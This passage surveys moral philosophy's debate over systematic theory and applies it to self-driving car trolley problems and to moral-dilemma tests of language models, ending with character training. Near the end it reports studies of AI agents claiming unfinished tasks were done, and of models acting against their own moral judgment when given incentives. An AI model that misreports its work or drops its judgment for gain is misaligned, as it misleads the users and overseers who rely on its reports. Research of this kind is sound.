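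A mother deciding whether her son may miss his grandmother's birthday to play in a football final is in a very different position. She holds no public office, she is deciding about one Sunday, and her reasons need to make sense only to her family. She can say that his grandmother has been low since her operation and would feel let down. She doesn't need a general principle for weighing birthdays against football, but if she lets him play after making his sister miss a party for the same birthday last year, she should be able to explain the difference.

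Williams thought even a weak form of the demand was out of place in private life. A worthwhile life, in his view, needs room for people to "feel more than they can say, and grasp more than they can explain". If the mother had to defend every decision in general terms, she might begin to prefer those that are easiest to defend.

A judge needs to be more systematic. Suppose a prisoner has spent the winter in an unheated cell and sues under the American ban on cruel and unusual punishments. Because the judge exercises public power over strangers, she must explain why this cell is cruel if an earlier court found an overheated one acceptable. But she can leave other prisons to later cases, and she can use the word "cruel" because her fellow citizens use it too. Cueni and Queloz point out that the Supreme Court even tries to settle as few future cases as it can.

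A hospital ethics board may need more still. If it has to say who gets a ventilator in the next epidemic, it can't wait for cases to arise, because doctors will have no time to consult it. It must also give reasons to families of many religions, who may mean different things by "dignity". So it will want a written order of priority, perhaps giving ventilators to the patients most likely to survive and drawing lots when their chances are equal. It can adopt this policy without deciding whether happiness is the only good or saying anything about promises or lying.

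Cueni and Queloz conclude that public authorities need only decide the cases that actually arise. This fits a judge well but a board less well, because legislators and committees often have to write rules for cases that have not arisen yet. Their rules must cover more cases than a judge has to decide, although still far fewer than every conceivable case.

Cueni and Queloz think careful reflection can usually meet the needs Nussbaum described. Someone who wants to avoid unnecessary suffering can see without a theory that supporting industrial meat production conflicts with that aim. Looking at whose interests a racist hiring policy serves, and whether its supporters' reasons are rationalizations, would tell her more about what is wrong with it than a principle about applying reasons equally. If she campaigns for a new law, she will need more explicit principles, because a law has to state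 whom it protects and from what.

They therefore see a trade-off between the benefits of being systematic and the harm this does to private experience, and they leave people to weigh the two in practice. But their line between public and private seems too simple. Parents have more power over their children than most officials have over anybody, and a daughter who always has to give way to her brother has good reason to ask for a consistent explanation, even though her mother may find it convenient to rely on an understanding she can't fully explain.

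### Needing a theory and finding a true one

A utilitarian may reply that none of this bears on whether utilitarianism is true, just as the earth went round the sun even when people had no practical need to know that it did.

The strength of this reply may depend on whether there are moral truths. *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* (2024) examines the project of building moral theories that are consistent, simple and deep as well as faithful to people's existing judgments. It concludes that the most natural justification for this project presupposes moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral truths, and that there may be no justification without it. A detective has reason to look for a single consistent story because something actually happened, but someone furnishing a room has no similar reason to make all her tastes follow from one rule. If moral views are more like tastes,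 the practical needs that Cueni and Queloz describe may be the only good reasons to systematize them.

Realists who build theories often take science as their model, as Tännsjö did. In *Ethical Evidence, Ethical Experience, and Shamelessness*, Chappell (2024) objects that they have a poor picture of science, in which scientists collect data and then find a general law that fits. Many scientists instead measure carbon dioxide or make vaccines, and a geologist's explanation of the San Andreas Fault is more like a story than a law. A theorist can answer that physics has general laws and that ethics might resemble physics, but would still have to show that it does.

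*Philosophical Theorizing and Its Limits*, a collection edited by Leibowitz, Coko and Nevo (2025), also discusses the comparison. It sets the anti-theory movement in ethics beside one that arose in the philosophy of science at about the same time, when Paul Feyerabend and others denied that scientists follow any single method. One chapter, *The Scientific Method and the Moral Method*, concludes that philosophers who model ethics on science should expect less practical guidance from moral philosophy, and that philosophers of science might do better to seek the kind of guidance Aristotle gave. This changes the older argument somewhat, since Williams had contrasted ethics with science, whereas these critics suspect that philosophers have expected too much of general theories in both.

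Chappell wants moral philosophers to count more things as evidence, including sudden experiences of value, which she calls epiphanies, and people's stories about their own lives. She thinks that if slaveholders say slavery did no harm, what the slaves say should normally override them. Tom Hurka, a defender of moral theory, asked in a comment on her post how being "struck by" a value differs from having an intuition. He wrote that people who rely on intuitions usually admit that these can be wrong, whereas talk of being presented with values suggests that such experiences can't be. Another reader asked what to do when people on both sides of a dispute describe real harms. For example, a town council might hear from a homeless man who needs a shelter and a frightened widow who lives next to the site, believe both, and still not know where to build.

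## Trolley problems in the ethics of self-driving cars, 2014 to 2026

A company that makes self-driving cars has to decide in advance how its cars will treat strangers. From about 2014, many philosophers, psychologists and journalists thought this meant answering a version of the trolley problem, which philosophers had invented for a different purpose.

### How a comparison became a question about cars

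In 1967 Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can stay on his track and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think he may steer. Foot also considered a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one healthy person for his organs, which nearly everyone thinks is wrong. The numbers are the same in both cases, and Foot suggested that the judgments differ because the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to help. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill fewer people, whereas the surgeon chooses between killing one person and letting five die.

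Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the trolley problem in 1976, later replaced the driver with a bystander beside a switch. Most people think the bystander may turn the trolley too, even though he would kill nobody if he did nothing, so Foot's explanation seems incomplete. But most people think it would be wrong for him to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. For Thomson, the problem was to explain why people may sacrifice one person for five in some of these cases but not in others.

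Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, points out that writers on self-driving cars usually ask what to do in a single, isolated case. In a well-known example from 2014, the philosopher Jason Millar imagined a car approaching a narrow tunnel when a child falls into the road. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar thought the car's owner should choose the setting. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, reply that somebody would first have to decide whether owners may choose, and that cars with different settings would be harder to coordinate.

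### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys that asked a total of 1,928 Americans about such cases. In the first survey, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

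Participants were much less keen to own such a car. When they imagined riding with a relative, their median likelihood of buying a car that minimized deaths was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 to 21 if the government required it to minimize deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the adoption of cars that are safer in other ways.

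The researchers paid participants 25 cents each to imagine buying a car that was not yet for sale, and warned that these attitudes might not last. By the spring of 2025 the American company Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless taxi rides a week, without promising passengers that the car would put their safety before other people's. A survey that describes a passenger's death in detail may make people worry about something they would otherwise ignore, just as they ignore it when they get on a bus.

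### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected far more answers. Their website, which opened in June 2016, showed users pairs of unavoidable accidents and asked which the car should choose. Users made 39.6 million decisions, from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine things:

- humans or pets;
- more lives or fewer;
- young or old people;
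- pedestrians crossing legally or jaywalkers;
- people of high or low social status;
- fit or unfit people;
- women or men;
- pedestrians or passengers;
- staying on course or swerving.

Because each scenario varied several of these at once, the researchers estimated statistically how much each one changed a group's chance of being spared. Users most strongly preferred to spare humans, larger groups and the young. Younger characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than elderly ones, so users spared the young about three times in four. Users had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course.

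Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The "Western" cluster included North America and much of Europe, the "Eastern" cluster Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" cluster Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where respondents also strongly preferred to spare women. Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality gave more weight to social status.

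The users had chosen to visit the site, so they were not a representative sample of their countries. They also had no way to say that the car should ignore a person's sex or age. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether having that option would change people's answers in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, a study of 2,352 people in Britain and the United States. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. A second group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9 per cent did. About 80 per cent chose to treat children and the elderly equally, but most people still preferred to save more lives.

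The Moral Machine's researchers replied that "treat equally" sounds nicer than the other options because it doesn't mention killing. When Bigman and Gray reworded that option, support for it fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6 per cent still wanted cars to ignore gender. The researchers also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who set sliders to show how much each factor should count. The most common setting was equality for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age. The sliders started from each user's earlier answers, which may have influenced the result. People probably don't want cars that discriminate by sex or status, but their view about age seems to depend on how they are asked.

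### Braking and swerving

All these scenarios stipulate outcomes that a real car could not predict with certainty. Nyholm and Smids imagine a truck veering towards a car with five passengers, which can escape only by mounting the pavement where an elderly man is walking. It is uncertain how heavy the truck's load is, whether its driver will steer back, and whether the man will jump aside. Many people who would refuse to swerve if it were certain to kill him might accept a 1 per cent risk of killing him, but trolley cases leave out such risks.

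In a simpler example, with invented numbers, a car is passing a row of parked vans at 30 miles an hour when two people step out in front of it. A man is standing on the pavement. When this is framed as a trolley case, staying on course kills two people and swerving kills one, so anyone who wants to save the greater number will tell the car to swerve.

But a real car would also brake. The table gives the expected number of serious injuries, which is the chance of hitting someone multiplied by the chance that the impact seriously injures them and by the number of people.

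| Who is at risk (invented numbers) | Brake in lane | Brake and swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in the road | 0.30 × 0.20 × 2 = 0.12 | 0.10 × 0.50 × 2 = 0.10 |
| Man on the pavement | 0 | 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 |
| Passenger | 0 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.12 | 0.275 |

Braking in the lane is now less than half as dangerous as swerving. One reason is that a tyre has limited grip, and the more of it a car uses for turning, the less it has for slowing down. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* goes further and argues that the best emergency stop is in effect always the best response. That seems too strong, since stopping would not protect a car's five passengers from an oncoming truck.

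The trolley version also leaves out uncertainty about what the car has detected. If there is a one-in-five chance that the two people are really a tarpaulin, the expected injuries from braking fall to 0.096, but swerving endangers the man on the pavement as much as before. The trolley version leaves out earlier decisions too, such as how fast to drive. At 20 miles an hour, the chance of hitting the two people might have been 5 per cent and the chance of seriously injuring each of them, if hit, 10 per cent, which gives 0.05 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.01 expected injuries.

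Himmelreich suspects that cars will rarely face a true trolley case. A slow car has time to choose, but hitting a wall would probably only injure its passenger. A car moving fast enough to kill its passenger may have too little control to choose. He offers this as a worry that depends on engineering, and he does not think rarity alone would make the cases irrelevant.

Pincoffs thought philosophers paid too much attention to hard cases. He did not make these critics' objection about risk, which is that the hard case is a poor model of the decision.

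### A policy for many cars

The bystander in a trolley problem decides alone and in an instant. Nyholm and Smids point out that engineers, lawyers, officials and citizens can spend years deciding how self-driving cars should behave, and may consider anything they think relevant. These groups must also decide who will be held responsible for a crash, a question that is left out of trolley problems.

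Himmelreich adds that such a decision affects every car with the same software. His examples are ordinary, such as how fast to approach a crossing when parked cars block the view. Cars trained to imitate human drivers may copy their prejudices, since studies have found that drivers' willingness to give way varies with a pedestrian's race. American courts also base damages partly on the victim's lost income, so a company could save money by making its cars drive more carefully in rich districts. Thinking about the tunnel case would not reveal either problem. Himmelreich concludes that people who disagree about morality need a political compromise more than a philosopher's solution.

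This criticism is also new, and it partly counts against Pincoffs, because the traffic judge he objected to is quite a good model for a self-driving car, which has no ideals or upbringing for its makers to respect.

### Who built the road?

The design scholar Nassim JafariNaimi makes a complaint closer to Pincoffs's. In *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path* (2017), she rejects the claim that society must accept algorithms that decide who dies in return for fewer accidents, calling such trade-offs false. She wants people to start from concern for those who die on the roads and to ask why some groups are in more danger than others, which could lead them to redesign cities as well as cars. Streetsblog's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) gives the example of a cyclist in a lane that cars cannot physically enter, who is safe from both human drivers and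 computers.

Pincoffs similarly thought that people should prevent many quandaries instead of solving them, and Caplan and Noble had complained that institutions define a problem before they ask an ethicist about it. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why this matters. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road at night. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software kept reclassifying her and did not allow for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Paved paths on the central reservation seemed to be meant for crossing, although signs prohibited it. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Better software, a better road or a more attentive driver might each have saved Herzberg without anyone having to decide whose life was worth more.

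Still, cities take decades to rebuild, and self-driving cars are already on the streets, so someone has to decide how they should drive on existing roads.

### Can a survey justify a rule?

Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that surveys show what people think, which may differ from what is right. So even if most people want cars to spare the young, it may not be right for cars to do so. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) adds that people may base their preferences on prejudice, and that combining many preferences yields only another fact about what people prefer. Bigman and Gray illustrate this with an imagined Moral Machine that forces users to choose between Black and white people. If the results showed a racial bias, nobody would conclude that cars should be programmed to follow it.

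According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad said that the original purpose of the Moral Machine experiment was purely descriptive. But researchers later suggested automating decisions by aggregating people's answers, which would make the survey a test of whether a machine acts morally. Awad and colleagues had warned policymakers not to treat their data as decisive. Their practical reason for collecting it was that people may refuse to use cars whose rules they find repellent. This is a good reason to find out what the public thinks, but not to adopt the most popular rule.

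Rawls's 1951 procedure is a better comparison for the Moral Machine than Pincoffs's work, which did not discuss opinion polls. Rawls's procedure counted only judgments about real cases, made by informed people who had nothing to gain, whereas the Moral Machine took answers from anyone online about cases that almost nobody has faced.

### Keeling's defence

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, agrees that engineers should not program cars with a list of answers to trolley cases, but he thinks the cases are useful for testing principles. An unrealistic case can isolate one feature of an act and show whether it matters morally, just as the ideal gas law helps to predict how real gases behave even though no real gas consists of particles without size.

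Some researchers have said that a self-driving car's main safety goal should be to avoid harm. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could brake and let him hit the crowd, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving the others. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to run him down. Most people would probably think that demands too much, so it seems to matter whether a car does harm or merely allows it.

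Keeling answers the objection about risk with the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty. A car should choose the act *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*w*) × u(*a*, *w*)

Here *w* is a way things might turn out, cr(*w*) is the probability the car assigns to it, and u(*a*, *w*) is the moral value of the result if the car takes action *a*. Keeling argues that trolley cases help determine u, which engineers need whether or not the outcome is certain.

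Suppose that, in the example of the two people in the road, the pavement is wider and the expected injuries from swerving are 0.02 for the two people, 0.04 for the man and 0.01 for the passenger. The total is 0.07, compared with 0.12 for braking, so swerving is better. But if injuring the man counts three times as much, because the car would be putting him in danger to save others, the total becomes 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.15, and braking is better. A trolley case could help people decide whether to give his injury extra weight. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, goes further than any such weighting and argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone unless it can do so without putting others at risk. He thinks this holds even if it is right to turn the trolley, because of how people share responsibility for safety on the road.

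Keeling's reply works only if people's judgments about certain deaths carry over to small risks. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill one person to save five cannot express this as a finite weight. If she gives the death infinite weight, even a tiny chance of killing somebody rules out driving to the shops, so she needs a separate view about acceptable risks. Nor can anybody measure whether a trolley judgment holds on a real road, as physicists can check the ideal gas law against real gases. Keeling has still shown that a lack of realism does not make the cases irrelevant. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* likewise argues that critics must identify a difference that prevents people from applying what they learn from the cases. Philosophers still disagree about this, as Nyholm (2023) reports in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles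 and the Trolley Problem*.

### Germany's rules

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government published twenty rules for automated driving. The rules require cars to put human life before animals and property, and forbid distinguishing between people by age, sex or other personal features. The commission allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries but prohibited offsetting one victim against another. It also held that genuine dilemmas depend too much on the particular situation to be standardized, and that no program can replace a responsible driver's moral judgment. This position resembles McDowell's view that moral judgment cannot be reduced to rules.

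The commission rejected one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data when it ruled out age as a basis for choosing whom to spare. Awad and colleagues thought governments that ruled it out should prepare for a backlash when a car killed a child to spare an adult.

Another rule says that people involved in creating traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". A commentary from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center suggests that the rule could favour bystanders over passengers and so lead to "suicidal cars". It may only mean that a car must not drive onto the pavement to save its passengers, which is much easier to accept.

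A 2021 German law requires a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics. European Union rules of 2022 contain a similar ban. Neither specifies how much risk a car may impose on one person to protect several others.

### Cars on the road in 2025 and 2026

Engineers do not usually write a rule for each dilemma. Roff explains that a self-driving car is likely to work with probabilities about its surroundings, choose an action, observe the result and choose again, many times during a journey. Its engineers decide what counts as success, such as how much to value a quick journey against keeping well clear of a cyclist. Many companies now also train neural networks on large amounts of recorded driving, which makes it harder to identify where anyone made a moral choice.

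In 2025 researchers at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers on similar roads. The driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. Choosing a different victim would not reduce the number of crashes, so these gains must come from avoiding crashes or making them less severe. Readers cannot tell from these figures how often a car faced a dilemma, because crash reports to the American regulator have no category for a choice between victims.

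The cars' known failures have mostly involved ordinary driving. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its taxis drove past stopped school buses. The next month, a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the taxi had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the collision. The regulator opened an investigation into whether the taxi had driven cautiously enough for a street near a school at drop-off time.

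Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Pincoffs might have liked this standard, because it describes a kind of driver instead of ranking the possible victims. But to program a car to be careful, engineers must decide how much it should slow down beside a row of parked vans, and how long it should delay its passengers to reduce the risk to pedestrians.

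## Moral dilemmas as tests of language models

Researchers still put trolley cases to language models, even though makers of self-driving cars can set most such cases aside. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from enormous amounts of text. Millions of people already ask these programs for moral advice, so it matters what their answers to dilemmas show.

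### From theories to Delphi

Machine ethics is the study of how to make computer systems act in morally acceptable ways. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen described its two main approaches in *Moral Machines* (2008). In a top-down system, programmers encode a moral theory, usually a version of utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, and the machine deduces verdicts from it. This is Caplan's engineering model with a computer in place of the philosopher. A bottom-up system learns from examples of people's judgments. In 2006, for instance, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die that he had marked acceptable or unacceptable, to test how well it could sort new ones without principles.

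Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, reviews the usual complaints that top-down systems are rigid and ignore whatever their theory leaves out, and that bottom-up systems may copy the public's prejudices and cannot justify their verdicts. Hybrids can inherit the faults of both.

Researchers mostly tested these systems on dilemmas, regardless of how they built them. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, found that simulated dilemmas were the most popular method of evaluation and the trolley problem the most popular dilemma. Another dilemma involved a health-care robot that uses lies and guilt to make a patient exercise. The survey predicted that researchers would keep using dilemmas because nobody had proposed another objective test.

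*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, a much larger bottom-up system that learned from 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. A user described an act, and Delphi returned a short verdict such as "It's rude" or "It's okay". Most of the acts were ordinary, which Pincoffs might have welcomed, but Delphi was still designed to produce verdicts.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that predicting people's verdicts is different from reasoning well. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger.

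### Trolleys, lifeboats and wording

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models 27 variants of the trolley problem from an online game, including a choice between a cat and five lobsters. They told each model that it was an ethics expert and required a yes or no with an explanation. Each model answered every dilemma ten times, once with a neutral prompt and once with each of nine prompts that gave the expert a particular outlook, for a total of 3,780 answers.

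The models pulled the lever 82 per cent of the time under utilitarianism, 63 per cent under deontology and 31 per cent under family loyalty. The researchers had asked them to reason from a different outlook each time, so this variation does not show that they were unreliable. Their inconsistent explanations are more worrying. The explanation contradicted the answer 14 per cent of the time under deontology, compared with 5 per cent under utilitarianism. With no outlook specified, even the best models agreed with the majority of the game's players only 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for a coin toss. However, the players may not have been giving their considered judgments, since they were playing a game about lobsters.

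The revised version of *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) tests GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and six other models on five classic moral problems. In the trolley problem, seven would pull the lever and one declined to choose. Only Gemini would also push someone off the footbridge. All eight approved of Heinz's theft. They disagreed more about which of nine people to leave out of a lifeboat with eight places. Four chose the artist, three chose the grandmother, and Claude chose an able-bodied sailor, though it also offered to sacrifice itself. The models placed most of their own reasoning in Kohlberg's two highest stages of moral development.

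Neuman and colleagues recorded models' verdicts and stated reasons. They warn that famous cases may prompt familiar summaries. A model that treats the lever and footbridge versions of the trolley problem differently may just be repeating what philosophers have written about them.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, varied the wording of a case while keeping its meaning the same, which neither of these studies did. He was replicating an earlier study that had found a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before answering, to be more utilitarian than the ordinary model GPT-4o. The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or no. Other versions reversed the order of "Yes" and "No", described the case in full, or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Himmelreich put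 each version to four OpenAI models 100 times. For three of the models, the table gives the percentage of answers in favour of sacrificing one person to save five.

| Wording | GPT-4o, lever | o3 (reasoning), lever | GPT-4o, footbridge | o3-mini (reasoning), footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 86 | 0 | 2 |
| Order reversed | 14 | 94 | 0 | 2 |
| Case described | 100 | 94 | 0 | 71 |
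| "Morally permissible?" | 99 | 97 | 0 | 53 |

GPT-4o answered yes to the original prompt only 14 per cent of the time, but it refused or gave no clear answer 69 per cent of the time, so the low figure may not reflect a Kantian scruple. Nine days earlier, it had answered yes to the same prompt 30 per cent of the time. A fourth model, GPT-4o-mini, answered yes to pulling the lever even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its apparent utilitarianism may have been largely a tendency to answer yes.

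Some changes of wording can reasonably change the answer. Someone can think that an act is permissible without advising anyone to do it, so the question in the last row is partly a different one. But describing the trolley problem instead of naming it makes no moral difference, and that change alone took GPT-4o from 14 to 100 per cent. Himmelreich measured verdicts and their stability, but he asked for very short answers, so he learned little about the reasoning behind them.

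### Agreeing with both sides

The consideration a question emphasizes may also sway a model's answer. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested three small models on 36 prompts, describing four scenarios in three ways for each of three schools of ethics. In one scenario, a company's rules require a manager to dismiss an employee who is sorry for repeated violations. The researchers praised leniency as mercy in one prompt and dismissal as steadfastness in another, and asked "Is this morally correct?" in both. Llama answered each with a qualified yes.

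The researchers translated the answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions between pairs, rather than counting opposite verdicts. Their headline figure of 78 per cent is seven of the nine pairs for deontology in one scenario, about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. Over all four scenarios, their tables show contradictions in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 for utilitarianism and 3 for virtue ethics.

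Some of these contradictions are doubtful. In the dementia case, one of Llama's answers made the rightness of the lie depend on motives and consequences, and another made it depend on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two statements don't mean the same thing, but a sensible person could say both in one conversation. They examined reasoning, which most of the other studies leave out, but their method probably exaggerates how incoherent that reasoning was.

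De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried to improve a small Google model's judgment by training it to argue about dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. That condition is only part of the philosophers' definition of a dilemma, which also requires that neither duty outweigh the other. The program could not check this second condition, so it would have accepted Plato's case of the borrowed weapon, in which the duty to prevent harm outweighs the duty to return the weapon. The model argued each case from five ethical outlooks, compared its own arguments in pairs, and received a reward for the better ones.

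The researchers then tested the trained model on other material. On ambiguous cases, training reduced how often reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict, from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent. The model also hedged much less. But in accounts of personal conflicts, it still sided with whichever party was narrating 44.0 per cent of the time, down slightly from 45.3. It accepted a user's slanted description more often (7.5 per cent, up from 5.2) and picked the right moral for a fable less often (53.4 per cent, down from 56.5).

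These changes are modest and come from one small model, trained once for each version of the experiment. Still, they show that a model can become steadier without judging any better. Training on invented dilemmas produced nearly the same confident style, so the novels contributed little to it. This would not have surprised Nussbaum. She valued novels for the fine perception they teach, and reducing a chapter to two conflicting duties removes most of what teaches it.

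### What can a dilemma score measure?

Dilemmas are useful tests because they cost little to run and researchers can put the same question to every model, including new ones as they come out. They also reveal priorities that general questions don't. Almost any model will answer yes when asked whether it values honesty and kindness, and only a conflict between the two shows which takes priority in its answers.

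*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 3,302 generated stories, each a moral dilemma whose stakes rise over five steps. For example, you find a wallet when you badly need money, then a stranger claims it, and then he pulls a knife. At each step, the models chose between two acts. Three models, including two of the nine, labelled the value behind each act. On average, the nine models chose care over loyalty 81 per cent of the time, but over fairness only 52 per cent of the time. As the stakes rose, each model mostly kept preferring the same values, though the strength of its preferences changed.

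Wu and colleagues also report that some models' preferences are not transitive, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. Their figures don't quite show this, because DeepSeek's preferences form a consistent order: it favoured care over sanctity, sanctity over fairness, and care very slightly over fairness. Even a real cycle need not be a fault. If McDowell was right about fixed rankings, a model with good judgment might favour loyalty in one story but not in another.

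The evidence on wording weakens this case for dilemmas but doesn't refute it. A ranking based on a single wording may reflect the prompt more than the model. But GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man off the footbridge in any of Himmelreich's four versions, and o3 nearly always endorsed pulling the lever. Researchers can find such tendencies by varying the wording and repeating the test, at least in the models and situations they test.

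Measuring a model's tendencies does not show whether they are good. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that a dilemma cannot serve as a benchmark, because a benchmark needs correct answers and dilemmas have none "by design". This is true of dilemmas in the strict sense. Many other hard cases may have a right answer, but researchers have to know it before they can mark a model wrong. They often use the majority's view instead, as Ding and colleagues did, and the score then measures agreement with the majority. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* adds that the more established such tests become as a standard, the harder it is for researchers to see their flaws.

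### Deliberating among several views

Yaacov thinks a machine should consider several moral views together. Earlier systems with more than one theory usually chose a single theory for each decision. Other systems combine the views using weights learned beforehand, but deliberation can change how one understands a case, and then those weights are no longer appropriate.

Yaacov's example is a care robot looking after Mr Johnson, who has severe cognitive impairment and is fighting off essential treatment. Concern for consequences favours sedating him, respect for his autonomy counts against it, and kindness rules out rough handling. The robot gives him a very small dose of sedative, guides him gently and reassures him. In Yaacov's design, a slow system would make such decisions by generating arguments from many views, discarding those that fall below a universal moral threshold, and weighing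 the rest with some allowance for local culture. It would also train a faster system for emergencies.

The robot's solution resembles Whitbeck's advice to look for an option that satisfies several constraints, and it is better than letting one theory override the others. But Yaacov offers only a design, and somebody would have to set the threshold. The Google experiment is another reason for caution, because its model learned to argue for all five outlooks with much the same confidence. A machine that can argue well for every view still has to judge which argument matters most in Mr Johnson's case.

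### Noticing a problem and acting on it

In all the tests so far, somebody has already identified the moral problem and usually listed the options. Murdoch and McDowell thought that much of morality lies in noticing that there is a problem.

Kilov and colleagues tried to test this in 2025. On twelve published cases, raters compared six models' answers with selected answers from members of the public, and rated no model significantly worse on any of five skills. But on new cases that hid the important facts among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at identifying those facts. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, are more optimistic. They added irrelevant material to 1,000 short cases, and eight models listed much the same moral features as before. This shows that the models are hard to distract,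 but their original lists could still have been wrong. In both studies, the researchers also asked for morally relevant features, which reveals that the cases contain some.

*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can identify a moral problem without prompting. Models drive a tractor in a simulated farm task and can use extra fuel to avoid running over animals. When the instructions said that moral conduct would affect the score, every model killed fewer animals, provided it could reason before acting. Under neutral instructions, one model described a pig as "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". When told that moral conduct would be scored, the same model judged that sparing the pig was worth two units of fuel, so it could evidently apply moral considerations when prompted.

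A model that recognizes the right act may fail to do it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examines models that act against their own moral judgment when they have an incentive to. In the two models that showed this gap between judgment and action, asking the model to think about what was at stake narrowed the gap more than asking it to restate the situation neutrally. So the moral knowledge a model shows on a test can affect its conduct, but it may need prompting.

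Longer tasks give models more opportunities for ordinary failings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that act on a user's behalf, describes an experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents that had email, persistent memory and control of computer files. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. A trolley problem would not have revealed this failure of honesty or care.

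## Training character into AI systems

In character training, developers train a model towards stable values and dispositions, either instead of giving it rules for particular cases or alongside them. They use it to correct faults such as an AI agent reporting a task as finished when it isn't, which is a lack of honesty rather than a wrong answer to a hard moral question. The approach fits the old argument that no set of rules could contain everything a virtuous person knows, but developers still begin by writing the values down.

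### Three documents on rules and judgment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and explains its reasons to Claude at length, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons, for cases where a mistake could be catastrophic. One of its reasons for avoiding narrow rules is that a model trained always to recommend professional help to people who are upset, even when this does them no good, may learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping the person. This is much the same fault that Winch saw in Mrs Solness. Anthropic also wrote that it cared more about Claude's ethical practice than about its ethical theorizing.

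OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published several versions of its Model Spec since 2024. The Model Spec relies more on a chain of command, in which OpenAI's basic rules come first, then the instructions of the company building a product with the model, and then the user's. Many of the remaining standards are defaults that users can change. The model still needs judgment, because OpenAI wants it to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the wording. The Model Spec includes many examples of good and bad answers. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told models not to adopt goals of their own, including enforcing law or morality.

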